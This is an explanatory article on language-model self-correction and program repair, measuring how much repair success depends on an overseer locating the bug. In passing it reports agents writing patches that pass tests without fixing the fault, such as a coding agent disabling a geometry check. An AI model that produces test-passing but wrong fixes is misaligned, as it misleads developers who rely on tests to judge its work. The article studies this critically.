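# How Much Model Self-Correction Depends on the Overseer Locating the Error

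## What self-correction consists of and who supplies each part

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model revises its own earlier output to remove an error. The term covers revision with any amount of help. A programmer may paste a failing test into the conversation, or an experimenter who knows the right answer may tell the model that its own was wrong and ask for another. In unaided self-correction, which much of the literature calls "intrinsic", the model receives only a general instruction to check its work and no outside information about the error.

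If models reliably find and fix their own mistakes, people can give them work that nobody has time to check. But a model that repairs an error someone else found has shown only that it can write a fix, not that it can oversee its own work. Automated program repair is a good place to study finding and fixing separately, because its researchers treated them as different steps long before language models began writing the fixes.

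### The parts of a correction

A correction has four parts. Detection is noticing that an output contains an error, and localization is identifying the file, function, line or reasoning step that contains it. Patch generation is writing the change meant to remove the error (in reasoning tasks, researchers call this correction). The fourth part is deciding to stop, which includes leaving a first answer alone. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, trace the split between detecting and correcting to psychological research on how people monitor their own thinking. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, adds localization as a third ability but reports rates only for detection and correction. Stopping gets less attention, perhaps because the person running the experiment often makes that decision without saying so.

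A short function that should return the middle of three numbers illustrates the parts. It is adapted from an example in The Debugging Book, an online textbook.

```
 1  def middle(u, v, w):
 2      if v < w:
 3          if u < v:
 4              return v
 5          elif u < w:
 6              return v
 7      else:
 8          if u > v:
 9              return v
10          elif u > w:
11              return u
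12      return w
```

For the input (2, 1, 3) the function returns 1, and the right answer is 2. Line 6 should return u.

Suppose a model wrote this function. An overseer, meaning a person or an experimenter standing in for one, could help at any point. An overseer who says "This function is wrong" supplies detection, and one who gives the failing input supplies slightly more. "Look at line 6" supplies both detection and location, because pointing to a line implies that the program has an error. The overseer could also explain that line 6 runs only when u is at least v and less than w, so u is the middle value. That explanation leaves the model little to work out when it generates the patch. Once the model has changed the line, the overseer can end the exchange before the model breaks the function again with further changes. Someone who sees only the final version cannot tell how many of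 these messages came before it.

An external checker is a program, such as a test suite, compiler or proof checker, that reports on an output automatically. It can do some of the overseer's work. For example, a test that calls the function with (2, 1, 3) detects the error with no person present. The difference between a checker and an overseer matters in deployment, where a test suite may well be available but the true location of the bug is not. Experimenters usually get that location from the developer's own fix, and researchers call such information, taken from the known answer, oracle information. A model that repairs its code after a failed test has not corrected itself unaided, because the checker helped it. If a developer wrote that test after learning of the bug, the checker mostly passes on what the developer already knew.

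Experiments often supply one part of self-correction and test the model on the rest. In some of the experiments in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), an oracle verifier detects errors and the model must locate and correct them. The baseline in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't give the model the error's location but does tell it that its previous answer was incorrect, so the model still has help with detection.

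### The repair pipeline

*You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps that most program repair systems share. The system first produces a list of suspicious places in the code, a step called fault localization. It then generates a candidate patch for one of them and runs the test suite on the patched program. If a test fails, the system tries again, until a patch passes or the budget runs out. An external checker therefore supplies two of the four parts, since a failing test detects the error before the pipeline starts and the test suite determines when to stop. The repair system itself supplies the other two, locating the error and generating the patch.

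The weakness of this arrangement is that a wrong patch can pass the tests. A patch is called plausible if it passes every available test, and correct if it also does what the developers intended, which researchers usually judge by comparing it with the developers' own fix. In the function above, a repair system could change line 6 to return the larger of v and 2. That patch passes all six tests in the table below, but it is wrong because it returns 2 instead of 4 for (4, 1, 9).

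GenProg, an early repair system that searched for patches with a genetic algorithm, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for 2 of the 105. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. They also noted that GenProg appeared to need the developer to name the source file to patch, so an overseer had already done part of the localization.

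Newer systems do far better, though the gap has not closed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, and it counts an issue as solved if the patch passes selected tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the projects' full test suites on passing patches from three coding agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). On average 7.8% failed. Using tests generated to expose differences, they also found that 29.6% of plausible patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand, and 28.6% were certainly wrong. One of these patches was for a geometry function that reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The developers repaired the faulty check, but CodeStory missed the fault and switched the check off in the situation where the error appeared,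 so coordinates that really were imaginary now got through.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, applied a stricter standard by asking four maintainers whether they would merge such patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents built on models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (both 2025), even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches. Some objections concerned code style, so the share of incorrect patches is smaller than the share rejected.

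### Finding the line from tests

A repair system with no overseer has to get its location from somewhere, and the classic source is spectrum-based fault localization. It runs the tests, records which lines each test executes, and ranks the lines by how closely their execution goes together with failure. Tarantula, a tool from 2002, made the idea popular by colouring suspicious lines. Most later work changed only the scoring formula, according to *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026), and the Ochiai formula, a borrowing from molecular biology, proved more accurate than Tarantula's on several benchmarks. For a line s,

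Ochiai(s) = failed(s) / √( F × (failed(s) + passed(s)) )

where failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line, and F is the number of failing tests altogether. The score is 1 for a line that every failing test executes and no passing test does. Here it is for the function above, with five passing tests and one failing one (a cross means that the test executes the line):

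| Line | 3,3,5 | 1,2,3 | 3,2,1 | 5,5,5 | 5,3,4 | 2,1,3 (fails) | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | × | × | × | × | × | × | 0.41 |
| 3 | × | × | | | × | × | 0.50 |
| 4 | | × | | | | | 0 |
| 5 | × | | | | × | × | 0.58 |
| 6 | × | | | | | × | 0.71 |
| 8 | | | × | × | | | 0 |
| 9 | | | × | | | | 0 |
| 10 | | | | × | | | 0 |
| 12 | | | | × | × | | 0 |

One failing and one passing test execute line 6, so its score is 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71, the highest in the table. In the passing test, (3, 3, 5), u and v are equal, so the faulty line doesn't cause a failure.

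The method works on this example, which its inventors chose to introduce it. It is less dependable elsewhere, because a line that correlates with failure may not be the faulty one. In a second example from The Debugging Book, a function that strips HTML tags, the top-ranked line is correct and the mistake is in the condition above it. In *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging*, Soremekun, Böhme and Zeller studied real and artificially injected bugs in C programs and found that the five most suspicious locations contained the fault only 10% of the time.

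Often there is no failing test to work from. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, collected 488 incorrect programs by three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B). The tests a user could see gave a usable location for only 44 (9.0%). The largest group, 212 programs, passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. A much stronger test suite raised the number of programs with a usable location to 177. For most of the rest, more than 60% of the function tied for the top fault-localization score.

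Researchers who want to study patch generation alone therefore tend to give the system the bug's true location, a convention called perfect fault localization. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), for example, supplies the faulty method. This is a reasonable way to isolate one step, but readers can mistake the result for the performance of a whole repair system. Liu and colleagues raised this problem about an older tool whose evaluation assumed that the faulty method was known.

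### What each part contributes

Simple bookkeeping shows how much is at stake in each part. Revision can turn wrong outputs into right ones and right outputs into wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the change in accuracy as (1 − a)·c − a·γ, where a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong outputs that the revision corrects and γ the share of right outputs that it corrupts. This is true by counting and needs no theory of how models work. Splitting c and γ into the parts of a correction gives

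net gain = (1 − a)·d·[l·r₁ + (1 − l)·r₀] − a·f·h

with these rates:

- d, the detection rate: how often the model recognises a wrong output as wrong and revises it
- l, the localization rate: how often such a revision goes to the right place
- r₁ and r₀, the fix rates: how often a revision succeeds in the right place and in the wrong place
- f, the false-alarm rate: how often the model takes a right output for a wrong one
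- h, the breakage rate: how often the needless revision then spoils it

In an invented example, a model gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right at first (a = 0.8). It detects errors in 100 of the 200 wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and locates the error correctly in 50 of those (l = 0.5). It fixes 30 of these (r₁ = 0.6) and, by luck, 5 of the 50 where it looked in the wrong place (r₀ = 0.1). It also raises a false alarm on 80 of the 800 right outputs (f = 0.1) and breaks 40 of them (h = 0.5). Revision therefore fixes 35 outputs and breaks 40, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

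If an overseer identifies which outputs are wrong, the model revises those 200 and leaves the other 800 alone. It fixes 70 and breaks none, a gain of 7 points. If the overseer also locates the errors, the model fixes 120, a gain of 12 points, though it is no better at writing fixes. Detection accounts for more than half of the change from −0.5 to +12 points, in large part because the model no longer spoils 40 right answers. If the model located errors less often on its own, the overseer's help with location would account for a larger share.

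Revision also gets riskier as models improve, because to break even, c must be a/(1 − a) times γ. Reitich notes that this factor is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open-weight models without outside feedback. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B (2024) corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Because about 89% of its answers were right to begin with, it made 122 corrections and 159 new errors, and its accuracy fell slightly.

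An oracle that decides when to stop removes the second half of the formula. Reitich reanalyses results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on 200 grade-school maths problems. The model first got 191 right. That number rose to 195 when the procedure left right answers alone, but fell to 183 when the model had to decide for itself whether to change an answer.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions that matter later. First, it assumes that the model is equally likely to fix a correctly located error whether the model or the overseer located it. Errors that a model can locate by itself are probably easier to fix than those it cannot, in which case the example overstates how much the overseer's pointing helps. Second, it assumes that the model corrects only errors it has detected, which is false for a model that simply solves every problem again. In Li's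 experiments, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) recognised 10.1% of its wrong maths solutions as wrong when asked, yet corrected 29.1% of them when told to check its work. For such a model, d has to mean the share of wrong outputs it revises, whether or not it would have called them wrong.

### The retained share

The retained share measures how much self-correction depends on being given the error's location, which helps in comparing experiments with very different success rates. It is the number of successes without the location divided by the number with it, for the same system and tasks. In the invented example it is 70/120, or 58%, provided that in both cases the overseer says which outputs are wrong. If the overseer says nothing at all when the location is withheld, the model makes only 35 fixes and the share drops to 29%, which doesn't account for the 40 correct answers the model made wrong. A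 retained share therefore means little unless it is reported with what else the model was told.

Program repair is the cleaner setting, because every task starts from a known bug. The retained share is then l + (1 − l)·r₀/r₁. It can be high either because the system is good at finding the fault (l is near 1) or because knowing the fault's location hardly matters (r₀ is near r₁), which happens when a model ignores the failed attempt and writes a new program from scratch.

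The retained share therefore cannot show whether a fresh attempt would have done as well. Suppose a model repairs 35% of its failed programs without being told where the error is. If blind resampling (asking again without showing the failed program or any feedback) also gives a right answer 35% of the time, the model has gained nothing from looking at its mistake. On multiple-choice questions, just learning that an answer was wrong helps, because a model with four options can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. Tao and colleagues compared models that had just learned of their error with a random reshuffle of answers. Their five main models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Some models beat the reshuffle and others did worse.

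## Java bugs repaired with the faulty line given

Java repair research has the longest record for calculating a retained share because researchers have tested systems on the same bugs for years. These bugs come from Defects4J, a 2014 benchmark built from open-source Java projects. For each bug, it contains the faulty program, a test suite with at least one failing test, and the developers' fix, which experimenters use to identify the bug's true location.

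In 2018, Liu and colleagues examined how much repair results depend on information about a bug's location. They looked at 14 repair systems, none built on large language models, and the 395 bugs then in Defects4J. Researchers ranked such systems by the number of bugs they fixed, although the systems started with different information. For example, HDRepair received the faulty method, and SimFix used a newer version of GZoltar, the program most of the systems used for spectrum-based localization.

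Liu and colleagues counted a bug as localized if any faulty line appeared anywhere in the ranked list of suspicious lines. With the usual version of GZoltar and the Ochiai formula, the list contained the right file for 344 of the 395 bugs, the right method for 268 and the right line for 263. The newer version raised these numbers to 374, 325 and 321. This standard is generous because a system may have to try hundreds of lines before reaching the faulty one. With the usual version, the faulty line came first for only 45 bugs and in the top ten for 140.

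They then built a simple repair system, kPAR, which applies six common patterns from human-written fixes, and gave it up to three hours per bug. They ran it with four amounts of help:

| Location supplied | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs fixed correctly | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ranked list only) | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| Faulty file | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| Faulty method | 49 | 23 | 47% |
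| Faulty line | 55 | 36 | 65% |

The retained share is 18/36, or 50%. For seven of the 13 bugs that kPAR fixed only when given the faulty line, the localization tool had not listed that line. For the other six, kPAR ran out of time, stopped at a wrong patch that passed the tests, or repaired only some of several faulty places.

The number of bugs with a passing patch barely changed, from 49 without help to 55 with the line. Judged by the tests alone, the retained share would be 89%. This is partly because kPAR stops at the first patch that passes. Without the location, it sometimes reached a line that wasn't faulty first, changed it in a way that passed the tests, and never got to the faulty one. Knowing the location therefore also protects a system from wrong patches, a benefit that a count of passing tests does not show.

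### Why researchers supply the location

Liu and colleagues recommended two separate evaluations. A new method of generating patches should receive the true location of the fault, while a complete repair system should receive no location. Most evaluations of neural repair systems have adopted the first recommendation, according to Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*. Liu and colleagues' paper thus became the usual justification for perfect fault localization, even though it warned about localization bias.

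The justification is sound, but limited. The newer GZoltar lists the faulty line for 58 more bugs than the older one, so a system that uses it could outperform a system that has a better patch generator but doesn't use it. Of SimFix's 34 reported fixes, only 28 were for bugs whose faulty line the older version could find.

Researchers often use the developers' fixes to select bugs as well as to locate them. They choose bugs that developers fixed within a single function, so a change to the function the model receives is already known to be enough to fix the bug.

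### Automatic locations in place of the true one

Campos and colleagues measured how well language models repair bugs when a tool's guesses replace the true function. They used 100 Defects4J bugs and six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first setting, the model was given the faulty function and told that it contained a bug. The second setting added a comment marking the faulty lines. In the third, the model was given the three functions that the spectrum-based tool FLACOCO ranked as most suspicious, and it had to choose which one to fix. Each model wrote 15 patches per bug. The score, pass@1, is the average chance that a single patch passes all the tests.

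| Model | True function | True function and lines | Three suspicious functions | Retained share (against true function) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.02% | 27.78% | 2.76% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.36% | 20.36% | 3.33% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.27% | 14.25% | 2.40% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 15.02% | 22.81% | 3.64% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 17.16% | 18.00% | 0.31% | 2% |
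| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7.41% | 11.81% | 1.61% | 22% |

Campos and colleagues give the drop as between 7.83% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the two models lost 77% and 85% of their successes. Two other models fall outside the quoted range, with Qwen 2.5 Coder dropping by 5.80 points and the distilled DeepSeek R1 by 16.85.

Most of the loss comes from FLACOCO, which put the true function among its three candidates for only 28 of the 100 bugs. For the other 72, the models had nothing useful to work on. If those 28 bugs were of average difficulty, a model that repaired them as well as before would still have a retained share of only 28%. The models also lost some repairs because they had to choose among the candidates. In 9.8% of the cases where the true function was on the list, a model that had produced a passing patch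 when given only that function failed in all 15 attempts.

So the experiment is weak evidence of how well the models can find a bug themselves. They could not look beyond the three functions, and they did not see the failing test in any of the three settings. When Campos and colleagues added the failing test and its error message to the true function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on these bugs rose from 19.02% to 45.33%, and o3-mini's from 15.02% to 48.50%. For all six models, the failing test helped more than the exact lines did. On a PHP benchmark, marking the lines lowered the scores of four of the six models.

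A system keeps a much larger share of its fixes when it can try the functions on the list in turn. *Hybrid Automated Program Repair by Combining Large Language Models and Program Analysis* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes GiantRepair, which collects candidate patches from language models (all from 2023), keeps their structure, and fills in variables and method calls that fit the surrounding code. Given the faulty function, it correctly fixed 87 Defects4J bugs. In a second run, it tried functions in order of their Ochiai scores and ran the tests on the patches for each, with five hours per bug. It fixed 64, a retained share of 74%, assuming that both runs used the same models.

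GiantRepair doesn't need the right function near the top of the list, because most patches to the wrong functions fail the test suite. Running the tests is therefore part of how the bug is located, by trial and error. But many wrong patches also pass. In the second run, 111 bugs had at least one passing patch, and for 47 of them no passing patch was correct.

Wu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *DebugRepair*, gave the model more information. Their system has the model add print statements to the faulty function, runs the failing test, and gives the model the printed values before it writes another patch. One Defects4J bug shows why this helps. A charting function limits an input value to an allowed range and stores the result as v, but then computes a colour from the original value. For an input of −0.5, the colour is −127 and the program crashes. A model that sees only the error message may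 force the colour into range, which passes the tests but leaves the mistake in place. A model that also sees that v is 0.0, which is within the allowed range, has good reason to suspect that the calculation uses the wrong variable.

The main experiments supplied both the faulty function and the faulty statement. In an additional run, Wu and colleagues still supplied the faulty function but replaced the faulty statement with the one Ochiai ranked highest in that function. Correct fixes fell from 224 to 164 (73.2% retained) with GPT-3.5 (2023) and from 295 to 225 (76.3% retained) with DeepSeek-V3 (2024). As with kPAR, the poorer location also increased the number of bugs for which every passing patch was wrong, from 59 to 67 with GPT-3.5 and from 64 to 81 with DeepSeek-V3.

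Wu and colleagues take these shares as evidence that their system tolerates imprecise localization. That is fair for statements inside a function, but the run doesn't test the harder search for the function itself, because the system is still given the right one. The run also replaces a true hint with one that may be false instead of removing the hint, and a model given no statement might do better than one given the wrong statement. The true location is still valuable. When Wu and colleagues switched off the print-statement debugging but kept the true location, GPT-3.5 made 165 correct fixes, almost the same number as with the debugging and an automatic location.

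The newest model in that study, GPT-5.5 (2026), was tested only with the true location, and it fixed 359 of 483 bugs. The figures for automatically found locations therefore all come from models from early 2025 or before. Stronger models clearly write better patches, and they may also need less help finding the fault, but these experiments don't test that.

### A known region instead of known lines

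In *RepairLLaMA*, Silva, Fang and Monperrus (2023) tried to weaken the assumption that the model is given the exact faulty lines. They trained CodeLlama-7B (2023) to rewrite the shortest stretch of a function that contains every faulty line. If a bug has faults in two places, the stretch also includes the correct lines between them, and the model has to work out which lines to change. When a bug is on a single line, the stretch is just that line, so the assumption is as strong as before.

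Silva and colleagues argue that a real system could find the faulty region by brute force. A function of N lines has N(N + 1)/2 possible regions, and three quarters of the faulty functions in Defects4J have at most 861, the number for a function of 41 lines. This search is feasible but would take a lot of computation. RepairLLaMA writes ten patches per region, so a 41-line function could require generating and testing 8,610 patches. Testing so many would also make it more likely that a wrong patch passes. The evaluation assumes that the faulty region is already known.

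Given the faulty region, the model correctly fixed 144 of 488 Defects4J bugs. Versions trained to work from the function alone fixed at most 45, a retained share of 31%. But these versions also had to write out the whole function or a description of the changes, which leaves more room for mistakes than writing only the replacement lines, as the model did when given the region. On HumanEval-Java, a set of short programs with deliberately inserted bugs, the retained share was 66% (72 fixes without the region against 109 with it). Short functions have fewer places to look for the bug and less code to rewrite, and either could explain the higher share.

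### From other people's bugs to a model's own

People wrote the bugs in Defects4J, whereas a model that corrects itself has to find its own. Its own bugs could be harder to find, because a model that wrote a bug by misunderstanding the task may reread the code with the same misunderstanding. They could also be easier to find, because the model's program is often a single short function, so it doesn't have to search a large project for the right file. The low shares in the three-function experiment come mostly from that larger search and would be a poor estimate for a model checking 20 lines it has just written.

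The failing tests are a bigger problem for the inference. GiantRepair and DebugRepair both use them to rank the code and to reject bad patches. Shares of around 75% therefore show that a system with a good external checker can do without much of the overseer's help in locating the error, but not that it can correct itself unaided. A model also can't rely on having such tests for its own programs. In Jha's collection of incorrect model-written programs, the visible tests gave a usable location for only 9%.

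Models may also have seen the Defects4J fixes in training. Campos and colleagues cite an audit estimating that 0.41% of version 2.0 had leaked, and a study that found substantial evidence of memorisation in some models but limited evidence in newer ones such as Llama 3.1. Memorisation would raise the number of fixes. It could also raise the retained share, because a model that remembers a fix doesn't need the location, or lower it, if the model remembers the fix only when it sees the right function and that function is withheld.

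Newer bugs provide a partial check on memorisation. Given the true location, DebugRepair with GPT-3.5 fixed 35 of 73 bugs (48%) that developers fixed after the model's training data ended. It fixed 46% on Defects4J, so memorised fixes probably contributed little to its total there. Only Silva and colleagues compared repair with and without a location on such bugs. Of the 90 single-function bugs from 2023 in GitBug-Java, RepairLLaMA fixed 20 with the region and at most 4 without it. It therefore retained at most 20% of its fixes, compared with 31% on Defects4J, as one would expect if memorisation had made the location less important on the older benchmark. But four fixes are too few to confirm this, and the functions in GitBug-Java are also much longer, which makes the faulty lines harder to find whether or not a model has seen the fix.

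## Contest programs repaired with a line, a region or no location

The Java researchers usually changed something else when they withheld the true location, such as how much code the model had to write. In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only what the model was told about the location. They had one model repair the same 640 programs with the faulty lines marked, with a wider region marked and with nothing marked, each under two repair procedures.

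### The programs and the help that stayed constant

The programs come from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. In October 2025 Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues collected 1,914 C++ submissions and paired wrong programs with correct ones by the same contestant. The difference between the two shows where the bug is. They kept only bugs that the contestant had fixed by changing at most five lines, because larger fixes had proved much harder and more expensive for the models in trial runs. Every wrong program in the set is therefore a few lines away from a correct one, though nobody could know this without the contestant's later submission.

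In one of these programs, a loop sums table entries, reading them from `f[n%2][0][i]`. The contestant's fix replaced `n%2` with `0`. In the most precise condition, the model sees that line marked. In the second, it sees a marked region, which is the block of code that the version-control program Git shows around a change. Here the region is seven lines that include the loop and the statement that prints the total. In the third, the model gets no location and has to search the whole program.

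The model always received the problem text, the faulty program, the error message and up to three failed tests. It had up to ten attempts, and an external checker ran the tests on each patch. So even without a location, the model had evidence that the program was wrong and examples of how it failed.

The first of the two procedures is ChatRepair, which Xia and Zhang (2023) introduced in *Keep the Conversation Going*. The model proposes a patch, and the procedure compiles it and runs the tests. If the patch fails, the procedure adds it to the conversation with the new error, or with a note that the original failure remains, and prompts the model again. After three exchanges, it starts a new conversation. Once a patch passes, it prompts the model for alternatives, since that patch may still be wrong. Xia and Zhang evaluated ChatRepair with the true location supplied. With GPT-3.5 (2023), it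 correctly fixed 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs, 57 more than the same model fixed without test information or conversation.

CodeCorrector (2025) first has the model analyse the program and infer what sort of repair it needs. The model then writes patches of that sort, and the procedure stops at the first one that passes.

### One model with two retained shares

Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues compared the three conditions using DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) with its reasoning mode off. The table shows how many of 640 programs the model repaired after one attempt and after all ten.

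| Location supplied | CodeCorrector, first attempt | CodeCorrector, ten attempts | ChatRepair, first attempt | ChatRepair, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines | 191 | 295 | 194 | 292 |
| Region | 106 | 179 | 93 | 237 |
| None | 80 | 112 | 128 | 205 |
| Retained share (none against lines) | 42% | 38% | 66% | 70% |

With the lines marked, the two procedures do equally well. Without any location, CodeCorrector retains 38% of its repairs and ChatRepair 70%. The model, the bugs and the limit on attempts are the same, so the difference must come from the procedure. How much a model depends on being given the location therefore varies with the procedure used. CodeCorrector's results alone would suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 can rarely repair these programs unless a person finds the fault first. Most researchers test with perfect fault localization, which would have hidden the difference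 between the two procedures.

The reason ChatRepair holds up better without a location is less clear. Its feedback after each failed patch can explain at most part of the difference. On the first attempt, before any feedback, ChatRepair without a location already repaired 48 more programs than CodeCorrector, about half of the final gap of 93. CodeCorrector may do worse because it settles on a diagnosis before writing any code, and a wrong diagnosis is easy to make when nobody has marked the line. This is a guess, since Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues did not test the parts of each procedure separately.

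On its first attempt, ChatRepair repaired 93 programs with the region marked and 128 with nothing marked. A correct hint shouldn't reduce the number of repairs, so the conditions probably differ in more than the hint. ChatRepair's original prompts, which Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues kept, ask for a replacement line, a replacement block or a whole new function, depending on the repair setting. Some of the apparent effect of location may therefore come from how much code the model had to write, as with RepairLLaMA. Over ten attempts, marking the region did help (237 repairs against 205), perhaps because ChatRepair produced fewer duplicate patches. With the region marked, 74% of its patches were distinct, compared with 51% without a location.

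Earlier evidence suggested that a better procedure can make up for a missing location. In *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 (2023) rewrite the whole faulty function using failed tests and documentation, but without marked lines. GPT-4 fixed 180 of 437 Defects4J bugs, about 10% more than the best earlier method that was given the lines. That method was a different system, so the comparison doesn't show how many more bugs GPT-4 would have fixed with the lines marked.

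*BRIEF* (2026) describes an addition to existing repair procedures. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-6-Luna (2026), the addition recovered between 86 and 206 Defects4J bugs per configuration for which the original procedure had found no passing patch. A second run of the original procedure would probably have recovered some of these bugs too. The experiment did not vary the location, but it shows how much a procedure can change what the same model repairs.

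How much a location helps also varies with the task. On *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real security vulnerabilities, the three best models repaired an average of 54.3 vulnerabilities with the exact line and 46.3 without it, a retained share of 85%. Gemini 2.5 (2025) repaired 62 with the line and 52 without it. Giving the models a wrong line was worse than giving them none, and lowered the average to 42.7. DebugRepair's retained shares of around 75% on the Java bugs may therefore be too low, since they rest on guessed statements.

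### Repairs that are really new programs

A model that is not told where the error is can succeed by finding it or by writing a new solution from the problem text. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues measured how much of the original program remained using a consistency rate, r/k, where k is the number of lines in the repaired program and r is the number of those lines that come from the original.

| Location supplied | CodeCorrector | ChatRepair |
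|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Region | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Without a location, nearly half of the lines in CodeCorrector's repaired programs were new, although the contestants had needed to change at most five. Some of its 112 repairs are better described as new solutions, so even 38% probably overstates how often it found the fault. In ChatRepair's repaired programs, 85% of the lines came from the original, so its higher retained share does not come from rewriting more. The measure is lenient, though, because deleting lines doesn't lower it, and a "repaired" program containing only half of the original's lines would score 1.

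In *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) used a measure that also counts deletions, and compared each model's fix with the contestant's own. The faulty programs came from Codeforces, another contest site. The models received the problem, the faulty program and the site's verdict (such as "wrong answer"), but no location and no failed test from the contestant's submission. The prompt included an instruction to change as few lines as possible.

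GPT-5.1 (2025) fixed about 89% of the 356 programs in the test set in a single attempt. Given only the problem and writing a program from scratch, it solved about 96%. For the smaller GPT-5-nano (2025), the figures were 76% and 90%. The instruction to change little may explain some of the difference. Even so, when a model can solve nearly every problem from scratch, a high repair rate without a location is poor evidence that it can find faults.

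Most of GPT-5.1's answers look like edits of the faulty programs, with more changes than the bug required. Where the contestant's corrected version was at least 90% similar to the faulty one, GPT-5.1's version was on average 83% as similar to the faulty one as the contestant's was. The figure for GPT-5-nano was 64%. A comparison of lines cannot rule out that GPT-5.1 worked out its own solution first and then fitted it into the existing code.

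Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues did not have DeepSeek-V3.2 solve the AtCoder problems from scratch, so their results can't show whether a targeted repair is better than a new attempt, a gap that Jha also points out. The results also can't rule out memorisation. The researchers chose recent submissions to reduce that risk, but DeepSeek has not published when the model's training data ends.

### Complex bugs and the value of a location

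Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues also examined whether the location matters more for some bugs than for others. They grouped the bugs by layout, meaning whether the fix touched one place or several and whether it changed more than one line in any of them. They also grouped the bugs by how many kinds of edit the fix made to the syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the code. The four kinds are inserting, deleting, relabelling and moving a part of the tree.

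The published results give the effect of location as odds ratios. The odds of repair are the number of repaired programs divided by the number not repaired, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the location made no difference. For CodeCorrector, the odds are 295/345, or 0.86, with the lines marked and 112/528, or 0.21, without a location. The odds ratio is 0.21/0.86, or about 0.25, so withholding the location cut the odds to about a quarter. For ChatRepair, the ratio is 0.56. The published ratios combine the two procedures, and the overall ratio of 0.40 lies between their separate ratios.

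| Type of fix | Bugs | Repaired with the lines marked, by at least one procedure and low-cost model | Odds ratio, region | Odds ratio, no location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place, one line | 251 | 78.5% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One place, several lines | 226 | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Several places, one line each | 67 | 58.2% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Several places, several lines | 96 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
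| One kind of edit | 278 | 75.2% | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Two kinds | 158 | 57.0% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Three kinds | 121 | 54.5% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Four kinds | 83 | 38.6% | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Bugs that required all four kinds of edit depended least on the location. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that repairing them depends more on understanding the program's logic. This is plausible, because once someone has marked the line containing `f[n%2][0][i]`, the model mostly just has to try another index. For a complicated fix, the marked lines show where to make changes but not what the code should do there. In the formula for the retained share, the fix rate in the right place (r₁) then falls towards the rate in the wrong place (r₀), so knowing the location helps less. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) supports this reading with an analysis of faulty patches, which suggests that the main difficulty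 lies more in identifying the root cause and choosing a suitable repair than in editing the faulty region.

The statistical evidence is weak, however. Only 83 bugs required four kinds of edit, and the drop in their repair odds without a location could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues analysed each group separately and did not test whether the groups differ. The grouping by layout shows no steady trend either, since bugs with single-line faults in several places depended on the location as much as the simplest bugs did. A weaker dependence on location also doesn't indicate skill if the model usually fails even when given the location.

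### Stronger models and models' own mistakes

In a last experiment, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues gave stronger models 211 moderately complex bugs, excluding any that at least five of the six cheaper combinations of model and procedure had repaired. ChatRepair with GPT-5 (2025) repaired 175 in up to ten attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) repaired 90, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 75 and Llama-3.1-405B (2024) repaired 49. Three more attempts with high reasoning effort raised the totals to 178 for GPT-5, 171 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 139 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

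All of these runs had the faulty lines marked, so GPT-5's 175 repairs show that it can usually write the fix once someone has found the fault, but not how many it would have managed alone. Reasoning may help a model find faults as well as fix them. If so, the shares of 38% and 70% are too low for current systems, because they come from a model with reasoning switched off. They could also be too high, because any repair that passed the collected tests counted as successful. That standard also inflates kPAR's share.

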